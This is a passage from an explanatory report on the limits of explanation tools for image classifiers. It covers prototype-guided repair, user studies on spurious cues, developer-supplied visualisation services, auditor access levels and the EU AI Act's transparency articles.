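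I2X takes the trained network's feature maps for many training pictures and groups the vectors from all positions into clusters, 32 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 128 for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The centre of each cluster is a prototype. One of the digit clusters corresponds to the corner on the right of a 7.

The program then uses versions of the network saved during training. For each version, it makes a heat map of every picture and averages the heat over the positions that belong to each prototype to get the prototype's intensity. If a 7 has two positions in the corner cluster, with heat values 0.8 and 0.6, the corner's intensity is 0.7. A regression then relates changes in intensity between two saved versions to changes in the class probabilities. Increases in the corner's intensity consistently went with increases in the probability of 7. Another prototype supported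 7 at some points and 2 at others, and Li and colleagues call such prototypes uncertain.

Their repair trains the network for one pass without the pictures that contain an uncertain prototype, then for another pass with all pictures. They compared it with two ordinary passes, averaging five runs of each:

| Network and data | Confused classes | Mix-ups, ordinary | Mix-ups, I2X | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, I2X |
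|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Cat and dog | 261.2 | 238.6 | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| InceptionV3, MNIST | 4 and 9 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 99.13% | 99.11% |

A ResNet-50 on MNIST made 9.8 mix-ups between the digits 2 and 7 after one training pass without the uncertain images, compared with 14.8 after an ordinary pass. Adding a pass with all the images lowered the number of mix-ups to 8.4.

The CIFAR-10 gains could easily be due to chance. The runs varied so much that differences of this size would appear about one time in five even if the method did nothing (*p* ≈ 0.17 for accuracy and 0.22 for mix-ups, treating the runs as independent). The uncertain prototype for cats and dogs was a boundary between black and orange areas, and the repair left out the cat and dog pictures that showed it. The experiment had no control that left out the same number of cat and dog pictures at random, so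 it doesn't show whether the choice of pictures mattered.

Li and colleagues also retrained the digit network with the pictures in a different order. The new network separated 7 from 2 by a dot at the top instead of the corner, had a different uncertain prototype, and misclassified more 7s as 2s. An old diagnosis may therefore no longer apply after retraining, and the developer may have to repeat the whole repair cycle.

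### Cues that nobody suspects

The people who inspected birds and ImageNet classes knew what kind of fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when users don't. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added one of three cues to a single class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to pictures of other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the class trained with the cue. They counted a network as sound only if this figure stayed below 10% for every cue and class.

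Heat maps highlighted the tag when a faulty network was given a tagged picture, but they often did so for sound networks too. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The simplest kind of heat map scored 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one on hand X-rays. On dogs, it scored higher for the sound network, 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network was faulty. No heat-map method reliably revealed the blur.

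Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
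| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a named concept affects a class, clearly rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated it 3, the middle of the scale and one point below the sound classifier, while people who saw no explanations rated the two equally. A developer who feels unsure about a classifier may still release it.

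Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a visible cue that the user already suspects, but can't reliably reveal an unsuspected one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some methods and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues.

The study didn't include synthesised images, which might work better for tags because a class prototype can show a tag even if the developer has no tagged picture to test. Prototypes would probably help little with blur, since people in the competition with planted faults rarely recognised a style that covered the whole picture. Neuhaus and colleagues' procedure partly avoids the problem, because people check whether each component shows the object or something else and don't need to suspect feeders or graffiti beforehand, although they do need to be able to see the cue.

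### Comparisons with simpler remedies

A repair guided by explanations is worth the effort only if it beats what a developer could do without them. The studies differ in how much of the cycle they completed and in what they compared their repair with:

| Study | Test of the suspected cue | What changed | Retest | Alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Photographs from the web | Nothing | No | None |
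| Singla and Feizi | Training pictures with added noise | Nothing | No | None |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | New photographs of the cue alone | Class scores | Yes | Training on other datasets |
| Bontempelli and colleagues | Birds on swapped backgrounds | Prototypes | Yes | Marking irrelevant pixels |
| Li and colleagues | None before the repair | Order and choice of training data | Yes | Ordinary fine-tuning |

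ProtoPDebug's comparison on natural backgrounds omits an obvious alternative, which is to crop the photographs to the bird, as Chen and colleagues had done. This removes most of the sea and sky before training starts. Cropping wouldn't help with a cue on the bird itself, but it needs no rounds of feedback.

Neuhaus and colleagues' figures allow the most direct comparison with training on more varied data. They include networks trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and then on the usual 1,000 classes.

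| Network | ImageNet only | With SpuFix | With ImageNet-21k | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The extra data raised the AUC about seven times as much as SpuFix did. SpuFix requires far fewer resources, though, and it still raised the AUC slightly further when combined with the extra data.

Wang and colleagues argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because the cues will remain just as common in it. The results for other datasets partly support this. A ConvNeXt-L first trained on LAION-2B, a much larger collection of captioned web pictures, scored only 0.879. One likely reason for ImageNet-21k's advantage is that it has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network learns to label a feeder as a feeder. This can't be the whole explanation, since "flagpole" remained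 strongly affected. Breaking the link between cue and label also worked in the breast MRI study, where training on randomly chosen patients greatly improved the ResNet-50's test accuracy.

Explanations could still help a developer choose which data to collect. To test this on the gown classifier, researchers could retrain three copies with equal numbers of new photographs. The first copy would get gown pictures collected at random, the second pictures chosen by someone who had seen the prototype, and the third pictures chosen by someone who knew only the class name. The prototype would have helped only if the second copy made fewer mistakes than both of the others on photographs not used in training.

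## What explanation tools supplied by a model's developer can establish

Most of the researchers described so far had a full copy of the network and could run any tool on it. Customers, patients and regulators usually have to work with what the developer shows them. A picture supplied by the developer can reveal a real fault, but one that shows no fault is weak evidence that the model is sound, because the developer chose what to show.

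### Microscope and Lucid

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of what the units in well-known image networks respond to. OpenAI puts the number of networks at eight in one paragraph of its launch statement and nine in another. They included AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. InfoQ (2020) lists three kinds of picture: synthesised images, the dataset images that activate a unit most, and plots of the unit's response to families of artificial images.

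Microscope was meant to help researchers check each other's claims. For example, someone might say that unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from an earlier layer. Each unit had its own link, so others could look at all three units within seconds. The link also identified which network the claim was about, which mattered because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. Visualising a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours, and OpenAI spared other researchers that computation.

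OpenAI generated all of Microscope's synthesised images with Lucid, a free library that Google researchers announced in 2018. Lucid is no longer maintained, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists it as archived, with the last code change in February 2023. In its documentation, Lucid is described as research code maintained by volunteers. It runs on TensorFlow but, according to the documentation, doesn't support version 2. Regenerating the images therefore requires an old version of TensorFlow or a port of Lucid to other software. Gorton used such a port, Lucent, to study InceptionV1 in 2024. Outsiders have also built their own viewers for InceptionV1 and CLIP, which was possible only because both networks are public.

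### Example-based explanations in Google's cloud

Google Cloud sells a tool for explaining the predictions of a customer's own classifier. Its *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes how the customer submits a photograph and the service returns the most similar examples from a dataset, usually the training set. In the guide's example, a classifier labels the silhouette of a bird as a plane. The most similar training images are all dark silhouettes of planes, so the guide advises collecting more silhouettes of birds. If the similar images had been mostly birds, it would have advised making the model more complex.

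The service measures similarity by comparing activations in one layer, and the customer picks the layer. Google suggests trying several and choosing by how often the examples belong to the right class, or by whether the result "looks sensible". This is reasonable for a search tool, but when the goal is explanation, a developer who follows this advice may discard the layer that would have shown that the classifier had learned something senseless.

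Google Cloud's *Configure example-based explanations* also offers four measures of distance, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose a layer has two units and the misclassified photograph has activations (1, 2). The numbers are invented:

| Training photograph | Activations | Squared distance | Dot product | Dot product after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 1.5) | 0.25 | 4 | 0.99 |
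| Plane | (4, 3) | 10 | 10 | 0.89 |

The bird is the closest match by squared distance. The plane ranks first by dot product, the default in the detailed settings, because its activations are larger. Scaling every list of activations to the same magnitude puts the bird first again, but the customer has to turn this scaling on.

Google Cloud deprecated the service on 16 March 2026 and plans to shut it down on 16 March 2027. It refers customers to the open-source tools SHAP and LIME, which score the parts of a single input but don't retrieve similar examples.

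### What the supplier decides

With the Leap Labs package, by contrast, a third party supplies the tool and developers run it on their own models. The developer then makes most of the choices:

| Choice | OpenAI Microscope | Google's example-based explanations | Leap Labs' package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | OpenAI | The developer who uploads the model | The developer who runs the package |
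| Model version | Particular versions of public networks | Whatever the developer uploaded | Any image classifier that returns logits |
| What appears | Units in all layers that OpenAI considers significant | A chosen number of similar examples | Classes the developer names, or only the first on the list |
| Settings | OpenAI's, for every picture | Layer, distance measure, search accuracy | Noise penalty, transformations, random seed |
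| What may be missing | Other layers and networks | Examples outside the index or with an excluded tag | Colour, if the developer switches it off |

A patient or customer who sees only the final picture can't work out what these choices were. If a hospital's software excludes all examples tagged "laboratory marking", a doctor can't tell from the examples that the classifier matches slides by their markings. The examples can also be out of date, because when a developer adds images to Google's index, the version in use keeps the old index until someone redeploys the model.

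Some developers disclose what their tools leave out. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's note that its viewer for a language model's features includes only 65,536 features and takes its examples from a public text collection instead of OpenAI's own training data. Even with this disclosure, a user can't tell whether a feature would look different on the original data.

Developers can also reduce suspicion by letting readers explore. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers who are worried about cherry-picking click on a neuron to see the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. This works well against a misleading choice of neurons, but it still hides the weaker connections, which could matter if there are many of them.

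### One unit, ten pictures or a hundred

The number of examples can decide whether a unit looks clean or mixed. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* includes a unit of InceptionV1 that responds to turtle shells and also to fretted instruments, such as guitars. Suppose that its top photographs are distributed as follows (the counts are invented):

| Photographs shown | Turtle shells | Fretted instruments | Likely impression |
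|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 10 | 0 | A turtle detector |
| Top 20 | 18 | 2 | A turtle detector with two odd errors |
| Top 100 | 80 | 20 | A mixed unit |

Existing viewers differ in how many images they show for each unit. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page from a third-party viewer for InceptionV1, shows the ten ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has up to a hundred per neuron.

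Instead of looking at more pictures, a viewer could draw ten at random from the top hundred. The ten would include at least one instrument about nine times out of ten. Gorton sampled more widely, dividing the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and taking photographs from each. For the turtle unit, the weaker examples might include baskets and tiled floors. Viewers might then conclude that the unit detects surfaces divided by lines, a broader description under which it would again seem to detect a single feature. A supplier could therefore make a unit look simple by stopping at ten pictures, or argue that units are hopelessly mixed by stopping at a hundred.

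### When the supplier and the recipient want different things

Besides selecting which pictures to show, a supplier could alter the model to change its visualisations while keeping its accuracy almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualisations.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a supplier can give an explanation that suits its interests without tampering with anything. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may sue. The bank wants an explanation that the customer can't contest, and it can choose from many that are technically defensible.

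Bordt and colleagues identify four things the bank controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data to which the method compares the customer. They tested how much each matters, using tables of personal or medical data:

- For one person and one model that predicts income, SHAP gave age a large role, while another method, DiCE, ranked capital gains first.
- On a credit dataset with 20 columns, they found more than 100 different answers per person to the question of what would have changed the decision.
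- Two models of diabetes gave the same prediction for 94% of cases, but the explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those for the same kind of classifier trained on random labels.

The effect of the reference data is easy to calculate. For a model that just adds up its weighted inputs, SHAP's score for an input is

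contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value in the reference data)

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income and neighbourhood ratings, and one applicant has 2 for both. If the reference group averages 5 for income and 2 for neighbourhood, income contributes −3 and neighbourhood 0. If the group averages 2 and 5 instead, the contributions swap. By choosing the reference group, the bank can blame either income or neighbourhood without changing the model or making an error.

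According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single internal reason for a decision, so there is no true explanation to compare the developer's explanations against. An examiner could check whether the explanations are at least consistent with the model, but only by querying it. They argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women.

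The experiments covered only explanations of single decisions on tabular data, but the argument about choice also applies to synthesised images. In the competition with planted faults, one method of visualising a logit revealed the smiley trigger and another hid it, so a developer who did not want to find the trigger could simply choose the second method.

The advice to ignore explanations applies less well to image classifiers. An examiner can systematically vary 20 columns of a credit application, but not all the pixels of a photograph. Someone who has never thought of forks won't test whether a fork makes the classifier label an image "cicada". An explanation can suggest that test, provided the examiner generates the explanation. Bordt and colleagues consider explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where both sides share a goal.

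### Access to weights and data

An examiner who wants to generate explanations needs more than the ability to send in photographs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Examples of what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, manual search for failures |
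| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as probabilities or activations | Searches guided by those values |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain | Feature visualisation, sparse autoencoders |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to its source |

The main argument is that no finite number of queries can rule out a failure the auditor didn't think to look for. Gradients let an auditor search for such failures much more efficiently, which is why the strongest attacks on image classifiers use them. Developers who know the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

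An auditor who has only the model's weights might discover that feeders trigger the label "hummingbird". Access to the training data would also let the auditor count the feeders in it and check whether the developer's proposed remedy addresses the cause.

While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

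Still, black-box tests have an advantage over every explanation tool, because their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points this out and argues that every audit should include at least black-box access. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cap "academic gown", that is a fact about the classifier, whereas a face in a prototype needs interpretation. Treating black-box access as a minimum is compatible with the other paper's argument that it isn't enough. The guarantee holds only for the version that the auditor queries, which may not be the one that customers use.

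Full access doesn't make the tools good, either, as the 2017 recipe's poor result in the competition shows.

White-box audits could leak a model's weights and the developer's trade secrets, so Casper and colleagues describe three safeguards. Auditors could run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model. They could work at the developer's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could bind them, as in financial auditing. The interface is the least mature option, because some harmless-looking requests would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

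### What developers can contribute

Developers know their models best. They have the training data, earlier versions and records of past failures, and they can retrain the model when they find a fault. An outside auditor with a few weeks and a small budget may overlook things the developer would recognise at once. Bordt and colleagues concede that even complete openness may not help an examiner who lacks the staff to use it.

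Imperfect tools supplied by a developer can also help find real problems in the developer's own models. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a study of the data behind models that combine images and text, used OpenAI's Microscope to examine a version of CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had kept private. It reports that the texts that most activated neuron 1543 were pornographic, which gave outsiders a glimpse of what the data contained, though the result doesn't show how much of this material there was. The problem was probably visible because OpenAI published units in bulk instead of selecting a few good ones.

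An invented example shows how much selection matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a gown classifier relies on faces. A prototype has a 60% chance of showing a face if the classifier relies on faces and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

| What the developer does | Chance that the classifier relies on faces, if the published prototype shows none |
|---|---|
| Generates one prototype and publishes it | 31% |
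| Generates five and publishes one without a face if possible | 48% |

In the second case, the public learns almost nothing from the picture, because even a faulty classifier would produce at least one prototype without a face 92% of the time (assuming the five are independent). The developer has seen all five and knows much more. A bad result is more convincing when the developer chooses which prototype to publish. If the developer publishes one with a face even though one without would have looked better, outsiders have good reason to take the problem seriously.

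### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

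The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method, so a provider could comply without using prototypes or heat maps. Bordt and colleagues had complained that the draft left the technical meaning of "interpret" open, and the final text is only a little more specific. The article also addresses deployers and doesn't give outside researchers access to the model, though national authorities have their own powers of inspection.

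Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right covers the decision, the explanation may include little about what the network computes. A deployer who bought the system also has to rely largely on what the provider supplied.

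The right under Article 86 covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. It also doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A patient whose scan goes through a classifier in a medical device may therefore have no claim under Article 86, even though Article 13 applies to the manufacturer.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter with an original application date of 2 August 2026. Because it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, it probably has little practical effect before December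 2027.

### Making a supplied explanation checkable

Open code is the easiest condition to meet. It lets outsiders see how the tool computes measures such as entanglement between two classes, and rerun the tool later. Lucid shows that publishing code once isn't enough, because the software that code depends on changes. The supplier should also state exactly which model the pictures describe. It could publish a checksum, for example, which is a short string calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.

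The supplier should choose the settings before looking at the results, and publish the random seeds and the number of runs. Showing every unit, or a random sample, prevents the kind of selection in the gown example. Showing photographs from the whole range of activations, as in Gorton's study, would make it harder to present a mixed unit as a clean one.

Outsiders need enough access to repeat the developer's analysis. If the network is public, they can download its weights. If it is private, an auditor could choose the classes and units, run the published code through a secure interface, and compare the results with the developer's. The auditor should also test the explanations' predictions on new photographs, since both parties could arrive at the same misleading explanation.

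Somebody has to measure how often the tool misses a fault. An auditor could plant faults in some copies of the model and ask people to identify those copies using only the tool's output. Suppose they detect 80% of the faulty copies and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. If a new model had a 50% chance of such a fault beforehand, a finding of no fault would lower that chance to about 18%. The true figure would probably be higher, because natural faults tend to be harder to spot than planted ones.
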